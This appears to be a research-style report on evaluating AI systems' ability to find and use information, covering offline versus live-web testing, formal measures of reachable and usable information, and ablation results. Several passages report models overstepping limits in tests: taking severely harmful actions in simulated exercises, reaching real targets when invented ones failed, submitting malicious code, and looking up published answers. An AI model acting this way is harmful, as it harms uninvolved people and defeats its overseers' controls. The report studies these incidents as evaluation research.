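Anthropic plans to keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When it tried its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions on the reported cases, they stopped all of them. That is encouraging, though the tools are more likely to catch cases their designers have already seen than new ones. Anthropic also ended some public evaluations and moved others offline. The offline scores may not be comparable with its earlier ones, or with those of developers who still run the same tests on the live web.

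### What can replace the open web?

An evaluator who disconnects a test from the internet still has to decide what to provide in its place. The options differ in how current the information is, whether the system can act as well as read, and whether a mistake can affect anyone outside the test.

| Access | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved domains | Current pages, software and services on the listed sites | Useful sites that nobody listed; close control over what the system does on a listed site |
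| Read-only access | Current pages from across the web | Tasks that involve sending, booking or filling something in |
| Stored copy of the web | Real pages, identical in every run | Recent information, interactive services and pages that nobody saved |
| Simulated sites | The chance to act without affecting real people | The variety of the real web, and good evidence about behaviour towards real targets |

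**Approved domains** suit tests that need a few predictable things, such as software packages, and CAISI uses them for its cybersecurity tests. But approving a domain permits access to all of it, as Exame notes in describing Anthropic's guidance for its agent products. A site that hosts open-source code, for example, lets visitors post comments and propose changes as well as download programs. An evaluator who approves the site for downloads also permits these other actions, unless she adds finer controls. The list of domains also goes out of date, so someone has to review it.

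Read-only access addresses the posting problem, but reading and acting are hard to separate on the web. Looking up a firm in a public register often means submitting a search form. If the evaluator blocks all forms, the system can't use the register, but if she allows them, she has to distinguish a search from a tip submitted to the police. Read-only access also doesn't prevent solution contamination, because the system can still read published answers.

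A stored copy is better for comparing models because a score, such as the 61 with web search on the Marlow & Pike questions, no longer depends on the day of the test. If the evaluator saves the pages and the search index, every model gets the same material, and she can remove any page that gives away the answers before the test. But a saved page only records what a site once displayed, so a system can't use it to run the university's analysis tool or send a new query to the property map. If a system follows a sensible link to a page that nobody saved, the failure is the evaluator's fault and should not count against the system.

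**Simulated sites** let evaluators test actions that would be irresponsible on the real web. For example, an assistant can send wrong invoices to an invented supplier without affecting a real business. But the sites take work to build and contain only the situations their builders thought of, so a simulated shop may never run out of stock or change its layout halfway through an order.

It is also difficult to tell from a simulation how a system would treat real people. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that Mythos 5 had been attempting, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

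A simulation is least safe when the model can still reach the live web. AISI's ranges, Irregular's fictional companies and the practice government form all combined an invented target with a real internet connection. In several of these cases, the invented target was unreachable, broken or apparently impossible, and the model found a real one. Evaluators who build a simulated site should therefore also close the connection and have the run stop if the site fails.

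An evaluator can combine these options. Suppose Marlow & Pike's assistant has to find a supplier's current delivery charges and email the supplier about a discrepancy. The evaluator could store the supplier's web pages and simulate the mailbox, with no outside connection. The assistant would still have to find the right page, read it correctly and write a suitable message, but the evaluator would not learn how well the assistant works after the supplier redesigns its website.

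### Do offline tests measure the wrong system?

An assistant sold with web search works on the live web, so an offline test measures something different from what customers use. This is a strong objection to basing claims about ordinary use on offline scores, because an offline test can leave out much of the difficulty of the job, such as choosing between contradictory pages or noticing that a price changed this morning.

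It also applies to safety. Anthropic's October cases came to light because models had been working on real websites. A stored copy of the police website would have had no working tip form, and a model with access only to the practice government form could not have submitted the real one. AISI similarly describes its own incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover before capable systems are widely deployed. If every evaluator worked offline, some of these behaviours might first appear when customers use the systems.

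But the live cybersecurity tests did not measure the systems on sale either. AISI and Anthropic had both removed safeguards that ordinary customers can't switch off. Anthropic later found that the misuse filters on its Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A test with the live internet and no safeguards has a realistic environment but doesn't reproduce the product. It supports a claim about the most that someone could do with the underlying model.

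For that kind of claim, an evaluator can store many of the tools and documents an attacker would want, if she can predict them. Success offline still proves that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, so an offline test can understate a danger. A developer deciding whether to release a model should allow for that.

When a live test goes wrong, some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer who had to reject the malicious code. The risk grows with the number of runs, and Anthropic points out that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times and that these tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles. If a model did something harmful in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator would expect about ten such events in 100,000 runs.

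A reasonable compromise is to do most testing offline and repeat a small sample of the same tasks on the live web. To support a claim about ordinary use, the live runs should use the product's normal safeguards, a monitor that can stop a run, and, for tasks that involve sending anything, sites whose owners have agreed to take part. If the live and offline scores are close, the offline score is a fair guide to how well the product does those tasks online. The sample would be much less informative about rare misconduct. Even if 50 independent live runs produced no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

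## How can a system's potential to acquire information be defined?

A definition of a system's potential to acquire information should cover which sources the system can reach, what those sources contain, and what the system can extract from them. A test's access list doesn't show how much the system could find out, whether the test runs offline or on the live web. One document may lead to others that aren't on the list, much of their content may be irrelevant to the task, and the system may not understand the rest.

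### Which sources can the system reach?

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any entity or system that produces information, such as a user, a tool, a file, a database or the agent itself. The paper records access in a *source permission graph*, which links one source to another if the first has permission to access or influence the second. User A has a link to her own calendar, for example, but not to User B's. The agent also has links, which let it access sources on a user's behalf. Databases and operating systems already keep records of this kind to control access.

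The graph shows only single steps. To find out where the system could end up, an evaluator has to follow them:

1. Start with K₀, the set of sources that are open to the system now.
2. Add every source that the contents of K₀ allow the system to open, and call the larger set K₁.
3. Do the same with K₁ to get K₂, and so on.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing. The final set, K*, contains every source the system can reach.

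Every round except the last adds at least one source, so with n sources in total the procedure ends after at most n rounds.

Suppose Marlow & Pike's office assistant starts with only a clerk's calendar. The entry for Thursday's meeting contains a link to a shared folder, so the first round adds the folder. The folder contains the customer numbers that the assistant needs to look anyone up in the customer records, so the second round adds the records. The records contain addresses and past orders but don't give access to any other source, so the third round adds nothing. The payroll file may be on the same server, but it stays outside K* because nothing in the calendar, folder or records lets the assistant open it.

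The assistant had permission to open the folder from the start and lacked only the address, so a permission graph alone would make the folder look closer than it is. Links between pairs of sources can also miss cases where access requires information from more than one source. If the records system required both a customer number from the folder and a date from the calendar, neither source would be enough alone. The rule in step 2 therefore has to be applied to everything the system holds at that point.

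The procedure also assumes that opening one source never makes another unavailable. If the assistant has only ten look-ups, or a link works only once, what it can reach depends on the order in which it opens sources, and there may be no single largest reachable set. When access depends on other people, whether the assistant can reach a file is a matter of probability. If a colleague sends a file six times out of ten when asked, the file is reachable with probability 0.6, and a file that depends on two such requests, independent of each other, is reachable with probability 0.36.

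An evaluator can run the procedure once with the connections she intended and again with those that actually work. In the exercises that Anthropic and Irregular misconfigured, only the second run would have included internet access.

The procedure is certain to end only because the sources and rules are fixed. In a real office, programs create files, accounts and permissions as they run. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), asked whether a subject, such as a user or program, could ever acquire a given right to an object, such as a file. They proved that an algorithm can answer this in restricted cases, but that no algorithm can in general, even "under surprisingly weak assumptions". The problem remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where rights can be added but never removed, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman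 Model*.

An evaluator can still compute an answer if she limits the number of steps and the number of new files or accounts. "The assistant cannot reach payroll" then means only that it cannot do so within those limits.

### Is the line between contextual and reachable capabilities sharp?

K₀ and K* roughly match what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual and reachable capabilities. The boundary is blurred, because they treat the addition in their calculator example as reachable but not contextual.

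However, a model that can browse to an online calculator already has the affordance it needs and only has to open a page, so using the calculator seems to be something it could do right now. Sharkey and colleagues could reply that the calculator is a separate affordance, which the model lacks until the page loads. But then every unopened file in a folder would also be a separate affordance, and hardly anything that takes two steps would count as contextual.

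An evaluator who counts rounds doesn't have to decide where "right now" ends, and can report that the calendar is at depth 0, the folder at depth 1 and the records at depth 2. Sharkey and colleagues' terms are still useful for cases far from the boundary, such as a system that would first have to persuade its operators to connect it to the internet. Depth is a poor measure of effort, because finding the link counts as one round whether the system reads one calendar entry or 4,000.

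### What do the sources contain?

Access to customer records is useful only if the records are relevant to the question. *Mutual information* measures how much a source reduces uncertainty about the answer, while *value of information* measures how much seeing the source first improves a decision.

Uncertainty about an answer Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. If X is what the source shows, then the mutual information is

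I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X.

For value of information, let a be the action chosen and u the payoff. The value of seeing X is

E_x[max_a E(u|a,x)] − max_a E(u|a).

The first term is the expected payoff when the decision-maker sees x and then makes the best choice for that x, averaged over every x the source might show. The second term is the expected payoff of the best single choice without the source.

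Suppose the assistant has to say which of four customers is owed a refund, and all four are equally likely. It scores 1 for the right customer and 0 for a wrong one. A colleague's notes give the right customer 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. Without the notes, the assistant can only guess, and its expected score is 0.25. With them, its best policy is to copy the name, and the expected score is 0.85. The value of the notes is therefore 0.60. The remaining uncertainty is −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.85 bits, so the notes carry about 1.15 of the 2 bits. (The score and the remaining uncertainty are both close to 0.85 by coincidence.)

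Suppose there is also a refund ledger, which is never wrong but is blank 30% of the time. It carries 1.4 bits, more than the notes, but gives a lower expected score because the assistant has to guess whenever the entry is blank. If a wrong answer loses 2 points and the assistant can decline to answer for 0 points, the ledger gives the higher expected score.

| Source | Bits about the answer | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 2 points lost for a wrong answer |
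|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colleague's notes | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Refund ledger | 1.40 | 0.775 | 0.70 |

The notes contain more right answers than the ledger, but they don't mark which of their answers are wrong. The penalty makes the ledger better than the notes because the assistant can tell from a blank entry when to decline.

A source can also carry information and have no value. Suppose 90% of invoices are correct, and approving a bad invoice costs as much as rejecting a good one. A checking tool that is right 80% of the time carries roughly 0.1 bits of information about whether an invoice is correct. But when the tool flags an invoice, the chance that it is bad rises to only 31%, so the clerk should approve the invoice whether or not the tool flags it.

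The value of several sources together can be less or more than the sum of their separate values. A photocopy of some notes adds no information for someone who already has them. A firm's headcount and average salary may each be useless alone for finding its total wage bill, but multiplying them gives the exact figure.

### Why no single ranking works for every task

Some sources are at least as useful as others for every purpose. For someone who can read it perfectly, a full set of accounts is always at least as useful as a copy with random pages missing. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell began to work out when sources can be ranked this way.

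In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined an experiment by how likely each observation is in each possible state of the world. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, it lets a decision-maker achieve every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. This standard is demanding because it covers every decision anyone might face.

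Blackwell's theorem replaces this endless list of decisions with one test. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state it in terms of *garbling*, which means passing a source's output through a further, possibly random process that has no other access to the truth. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone with only A's output could use such a process to produce B's output with the right probabilities. According to the theorem, A is at least as good as B for every payoff and every set of starting probabilities if and only if B is a garbling of A.

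One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. If B is a garbling of A, then anyone with A can garble it herself and do whatever she would have done with B. The other direction is much harder, and in 1951 Blackwell proved it only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

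The notes and the ledger fail the test in both directions. If someone with the ledger filled in the blanks by guessing, only 77.5% of the entries would be right, compared with 85% for the notes. Someone with the notes can't turn them into the ledger, because she doesn't know which entries to erase. The theorem therefore implies that each source is better for some task, and the table gives an example of each.

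No single score for the richness of a source, whether in bits, pages or anything else, can be right for every task. A score ranks any two sources or makes them equal, but the notes and the ledger have no order that holds for every task. Garbling a source can never increase its mutual information with the state of the world, yet a source with more mutual information can still be less useful. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, one source carries about 0.66 bits about the state of the world and another about 0.31, but the best expected payoff is 0.375 with the first and 0.5 with the second. Much of the first source's information helps to identify a state in which every action has a payoff of zero.

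An evaluator can rank some sources without specifying a task. For example, a document is at least as useful as a summary written only from that document, whatever the task. But this ranking, which follows from Blackwell's theorem, assumes a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of whatever she sees. A model with a short context window may do better with a two-page summary than with the full 400-page report, even though the summary contains no information that the report lacks.

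### How much can the system extract?

An encrypted file is a clear example of information that is present but unavailable. Suppose the answer to the refund question is in a file that the assistant can open but has no key to decrypt. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the mutual information between the file and the answer is still the full 2 bits, even though the assistant can't make sense of the text.

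Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to whoever has to use it. They start with a *predictive family*, V, the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method f takes the evidence x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the average surprise under the best method in the family:

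H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the observer sees no evidence. The *usable information* from X to Y is the difference between them:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only methods that cannot break the encryption, the assistant can do no better than give each customer a probability of 0.25, with or without the file, so the usable information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. With the key, it rises to 2 bits. If the file is readable but confusing, and the best method in V always gives the right customer a probability of 0.5, then 1 bit of uncertainty remains and 1 bit is usable.

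Decrypting a file increases the usable information it holds about the answer, even though no computation on a source can increase its mutual information with anything else, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage of their definition, since much of machine learning consists of turning data into a form that makes prediction easier.

Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be very hard, so the primes may provide far more usable information about the product than the product provides about the primes. A system can sometimes get the answer from a source it can reach instead of computing it, as some models did when they looked up factors in FactorDB during CAISI's cryptography challenges.

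The choice of V can matter even when nothing is encrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a V that contains only linear predictors. If the evidence encodes the answer in a strongly nonlinear way, the total information may be high while the usable information is low.

Usable information as Xu and colleagues define it is never negative, because they require the family of methods to include the option of ignoring the evidence. A particular system might not ignore evidence that makes its predictions worse. The small model in the first section, for example, lost accuracy when it read inaccurate documents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative. If a model gives the right customer a probability of 0.25 without a document and 0.125 with it, the document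 provides −1 bit of usable information on that question. An evaluator who tests one fixed system therefore measures what that system gains or loses from a source, which can be less than the best method in a wider family would gain.

Xu and colleagues also prove that evaluators can estimate usable information from a sample of questions, within a margin of error that depends on how complex the family is. For families that are not too complex, the margin typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. To calculate the estimate, evaluators need the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers, which a product that returns only text doesn't supply directly.

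What a system can extract also affects which sources it can reach. The assistant can get from the calendar to the folder only if it recognises the link. A key found in the folder could let it read an encrypted file, which might contain another link. The procedure for finding K* should therefore add a source only if the system can use whatever leads to it.

### Which observations could be worth having?

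A *causal influence diagram* can sometimes show an evaluator which missing information would help a system before she has any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws one as a network of arrows between three kinds of node: ordinary variables, decisions and payoffs. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing.

A variable X could be worth seeing if adding an arrow from X to the decision in the diagram could raise the best achievable payoff. This test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. The diagram alone can often settle the question. X is worthless if no path in the diagram lets it carry information about the payoff once the decision and everything else the decision-maker sees are fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion finds every worthless observation that can be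 identified from the arrows alone. If the criterion doesn't rule X out, seeing X would help under some probabilities and payoffs consistent with the diagram, but not necessarily under the actual ones.

One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the example's causal diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of her education and, in turn, her grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The predictor receives both school and gender as inputs, but only the school helps it predict grades.

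Race isn't useful either when the predictor already has the school as an input, because in this diagram race affects grades only through the school. If the university removes that input, race becomes useful. An evaluator who removes one source of information may therefore make another more valuable. At Marlow & Pike, last year's invoices may add nothing for an assistant that can open the current price list, but they become a useful guide to prices if someone removes the list.

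The diagrams show whether an observation could be valuable but not how valuable. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to know the causal relationships in advance, and that relationships that change over time are hard to express in a diagram. The test also covers only the variables in the diagram. If there is no node for the colleague at the next desk, the test won't show that asking her would help. Writing a complete list of nodes may be impossible.

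### What would the system do if it tried?

A system may fail to find information because it can't, or because it was doing something else. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin separate these cases by treating a capability as something a model would reliably succeed in doing if it tried. The model only has to succeed reliably under some set of background conditions, such as prompts and software settings, and it counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task.

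Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is "trying" to do a task by changing the input. The word implies nothing about the model's inner life. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. For example, if a model is instructed to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34, it will be right by coincidence. Changing 23 to 24 exposes this, because the model still outputs 57 when the correct answer is 58.

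The same test works for information in documents. If the evaluator changes the operating profit in an annual report from £2.1 million to £2.6 million, a system that gets its answer from the report should change that answer. If she only renames the file, the answer should stay the same. A system that recalls the published figure from training will fail the first check, even if its original answer was correct.

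Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, an evaluator tests many questions in several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how reliably the remaining attempts succeed. This is sensible for the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiments that saw a planted solution and didn't use it, since their low scores are weak evidence that they couldn't have used it. But the protocol can also make a nearly useless system look capable. If an assistant attempts only 5 of 100 questions and gets all 5 right, its success rate is 100%, even though the clerk using it gets only five answers. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when few attempts remain.

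The phrase "some set of background conditions" causes a further difficulty, because a prompting strategy may be any procedure that turns a question into an input. Such a procedure could work out the answer and put it in the prompt. A model that only copied the answer would then pass the test, because its output would change whenever the question did. The definition needs to limit what the conditions can supply, so that the model doesn't get credit for the evaluator's work. For deployed systems, Harding and Sharadin have the evaluator hold fixed everything that the user can't change.

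*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on capability as a matter of degree. It treats a capability as a disposition, which a system can have without ever displaying it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The paper represents a capability as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the system's own properties, θ. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies the situation, and records how the probability changes.

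Voudouris and colleagues argue that an average benchmark score doesn't do this. They compare it to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting the temperature as 62.5% because five reacted. Similarly, the 74 correct answers with the Marlow & Pike folder don't show whether the system would still succeed if the right page were three links away instead of one, or if the folder held 5,000 files. Plotting success against the number of links would show where the system begins to fail, if the evaluator is right that links are what make the task hard. Voudouris and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet have mature theories of which features matter.

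They also distinguish capabilities, which vary with how demanding a task is, from propensities, which vary with incentives. Acquiring information involves both. For example, an assistant may be able to follow three links yet stop after one because it was instructed to keep its replies short.

Voudouris and colleagues list tool availability among the features of a situation that might matter, but they also say that a model with search tools has different capabilities from the same model alone. They compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box, where an evaluator has to decide whether she is testing the glass or the glass and box together. Harding and Sharadin's practical rule is to treat whatever stays the same across all the evaluations as part of the model. This rule also helps classify the technical manual, which was hard to place under Sharkey and colleagues' scheme. The manual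 is part of the system if it's present in every test, and part of the situation if the evaluator adds and removes it.

### A measure needs a task, a starting point and a budget

The three parts combine into one quantity. Let u be the payoff for a task, K₀ the sources open at the start, and b the budget of steps or computation. The system's potential to acquire information is the highest expected u it can achieve from K₀ within b, minus the highest it can achieve from K₀ within b without opening new sources. Reach determines which sources the system can open, their contents determine how much they could help, and the limits of the system and its budget determine how much of that help it gets.

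The office assistant example shows how much the result depends on these choices. Suppose the customer records and the colleague's notes each identify the customer who is owed a refund with 85% reliability, the calendar and folder contain nothing about refunds, and the assistant reads all of them perfectly. The budget here is the number of new sources the assistant can open.

| Task | Open at the start | Budget | Best expected score | Gain from new sources |
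|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is owed a refund? | Calendar | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Who is owed a refund? | Calendar | 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Who is owed a refund? | Calendar and folder | 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Same question, 2 points lost for a wrong answer | Calendar | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| When is Thursday's meeting? | Calendar | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a budget of one, opening the folder appears worthless, even though it's necessary to reach the records. An evaluator who valued each source separately would make this mistake with any budget. The last row also shows a gain of 0, but that is because the assistant already has the answer.

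These figures are for the best the assistant could do, and a real system may do worse by opening the wrong file or never looking. They also depend on the scoring rule the evaluator chooses. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. An evaluator who reports that the assistant has "a high potential to acquire information" therefore has to specify the task, the starting sources, and the budget.

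## How is the ability to find and use information measured?

Evaluators measure how much a source improves a system's performance by running the same tasks with and without the source. To measure how well a system finds information, they ask it questions whose answers are hard to find, then record how many it answers correctly and the resources it used to search.

### Running the same questions with and without a source

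Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions about Marlow & Pike's suppliers. The assistant answers 20 correctly with no sources and 35 with a folder of supplier contracts. In this ablation, the folder raises this assistant's score on these questions by 15 percentage points.

She should use the same questions in both runs and compare the results question by question, which makes the ablation *paired*. Suppose that with the folder, 18 wrong answers became right and 3 right answers became wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 6 to 24 points. If she had used a different set of 100 questions for each run and got the same two scores, the interval would run from about 3 to 27, because one set might have been easier.

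The 3 lost answers are worth reading because an out-of-date contract may have misled the assistant. But models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so she can repeat each condition several times to see how many answers change between identical runs.

She also has to keep the rest of the test the same, changing only the prompt so that it describes the access the assistant actually has. She must decide whether to keep the total token budget fixed, because an assistant that no longer reads contracts has more tokens left for searching. If she keeps it fixed, she measures what the folder adds after the assistant has adjusted to losing it, which is usually what a buyer needs to know.

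### Documents, search or both?

A *factorial* test runs every combination of sources. With the folder and a search engine there are four combinations:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | 20% | 50% |
| **With documents** | 35% | 55% |

The documents add 15 points when the assistant has nothing else, but only 5 when it already has search. Search adds 30 points alone and 20 when the assistant already has the documents. Together they add 35 points, 10 fewer than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is the *interaction*, 55 − 50 − 35 + 20 = −10. It is negative here because the sources overlap, perhaps since some suppliers publish their terms online. Headcount and average salary would have a positive interaction, because calculating the wage bill requires both.

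To divide the 35 points between the two sources, the evaluator can average over the order in which she might have added them. If the documents come first, they get 15 points and search gets 20. If search comes first, it gets 30 and the documents get 5. The averages are 10 points for the documents and 25 for search, which add up to 35. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. With n sources, the credit for source i is

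φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the score with the set of sources S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

The 10-point figure divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to buying because no purchase Marlow & Pike could make would add 10 points. If it already pays for search, the contracts will add 5 points. If it has neither source and can afford only the contracts, they will add 15.

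Removing one source at a time from the full set takes fewer runs than a full factorial test, but it misses overlap. If the folder contains two copies of a price list, removing either copy changes nothing, so both look worthless, even though removing both might lower the score sharply. A full factorial test catches this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added source, from 32 for five sources to 1,024 for ten. Evaluators with many sources can run a selected fraction of the combinations if they assume that interactions among three or more sources are small. Alternatively, they can estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orderings.

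Detecting an interaction also takes more questions than detecting a simple gain. Suppose the 5-point gain from adding the documents to search came from 9 answers that improved and 4 that got worse. The gain's 95% interval would run from about −2 to 12 points, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the documents help once the assistant has search. The interval for the interaction would be even wider, because it combines the uncertainty in two gains.

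### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Developers publish rough ablations in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The scores below for Humanity's Last Exam come from Google DeepMind's comparison page, from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, and from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards.

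| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

Tools improve accuracy less for models that know more. This is partly because stronger models have fewer wrong answers to correct, but the net gain is also smaller as a share of the questions they missed without tools. It equals 22% of those questions for Opus 4.6 and 10% for Fable 5.1. Searching may not be able to settle the remaining questions.

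The "tools" differed between rows, however. According to hugobowne, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on *Humanity's Last Exam*, with older material compacted. Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million tokens without compaction and let its page-fetching tool open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Some of the fall in the gain could therefore come from these tighter conditions. Small differences between rows also mean little, since R&D World's table gives Mythos 5 scores of 59.0% and 64.5%, about a point higher than the figures in Anthropic's later card.

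These gains measure the combined effect of web search, page fetching and code execution, which Fable 5.1 received together. Running code can help with a calculation without supplying any new facts. To separate the effects of search and code, Anthropic would have to run the exam with search only and with code only, as in the factorial test.

On Chartography, a set of 100 questions about unusual charts, the tools let models crop the chart image and analyse the file with code, but supplied no outside information. Fable 5.1's score rose from 42.6% without tools to 86.2% with them, and Opus 5's rose from 29.6% to 83.0%, so the gap between the models shrank from 13 points to about 3. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the tools increased the usable information in the chart, and they helped Opus 5 more, which was the worse of the two at reading charts unaided.

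The reported gain from tools can be small. On ArXivMath, which takes problems from recent mathematics papers, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Anthropic ran each of the 49 problems four times, so the gain amounts to 5 more correct answers out of 196.

An ablation can also remove information that the system produced itself, such as its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the standard test discards the agent's reasoning after every move. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

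### Does the answer follow the source?

A higher score with a source doesn't prove that the system took the answer from it. The extra document might prompt the system to search more carefully or change how it words its reply. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (July 2026), Luo and Peng tested for this by adding a third condition in which the source contains a wrong answer.

Luo and Peng took questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and ran an agent on each question three times. In one run, the agent had only the information the benchmark allows. In another, they edited one of the sources to include a sentence with the correct answer. In the third, they added the same sentence to the same source but replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type and similar length. If the source helps only by being available,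 the two edited versions should help equally.

Researchers tested each model on 135 questions through each of four channels (document retrieval, a structured tool, a memory store and messages from another agent), which gave 540 comparisons per model.

| Model | No added answer (%) | Correct answer added (%) | Wrong answer added (%) | Correct minus wrong (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
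| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 25.9 (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | 23.9 (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 19.1 (13.5 to 24.8) |

The models' answers depended on the answer given in the source. One agent could not correctly name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film without a source. It answered correctly when the source named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and when the source gave a wrong name instead, it repeated that name.

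All three models scored 7 to 8 points lower with a false sentence than with no added sentence. The difference between the correct and false conditions therefore combines the benefit of a correct sentence with the harm of a false one, and Luo and Peng caution that it can't separate them. The gain from a correct sentence over no added sentence, which was 11 to 18 points, is a better measure of how much a source helps.

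The effect persisted when no single source gave the answer. In a smaller test of 36 questions, one source linked the question to a meaningless code and another linked the code to the answer. The correct version still scored higher than the wrong one, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. Luo and Peng also tried to detect copied answers by looking for one source that covered both the question and the answer. This worked very well when a single sentence contained both, but when they split the information between two sources, copied answers usually got lower suspicion scores than honest ones. An evaluator who checks documents one at a time could easily miss an answer assembled from two.

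Supplying answers can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one when no answer was added. When the sources contained correct answers, it scored 0.6 points lower, but the interval (−5.2 to 4.1) includes zero, so the order may not have reversed.

The study's evidence is narrow because all the questions come from one benchmark and the selection favours short answers. The four channels draw on the same documents, so they are more like one experiment repeated in four formats. The scoring is also sensitive to wording. The larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower when the source gave the correct answer under a different name than when it had no source. The models tested are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

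### What does AI add to the sources people already have?

Ablation can also treat the AI system itself as the source. To measure how much a chatbot helps amateurs do something dangerous, an evaluator needs to compare how well they do with it and how well they do with the books, videos and websites they could use anyway. If the comparison group had nothing, the evaluator would credit the chatbot for facts that anyone can look up.

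The usual design is a randomised trial in which all participants can use ordinary sources and a randomly chosen group can also use the AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and asked them to carry out tasks that together model a virology procedure. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants could use AI.

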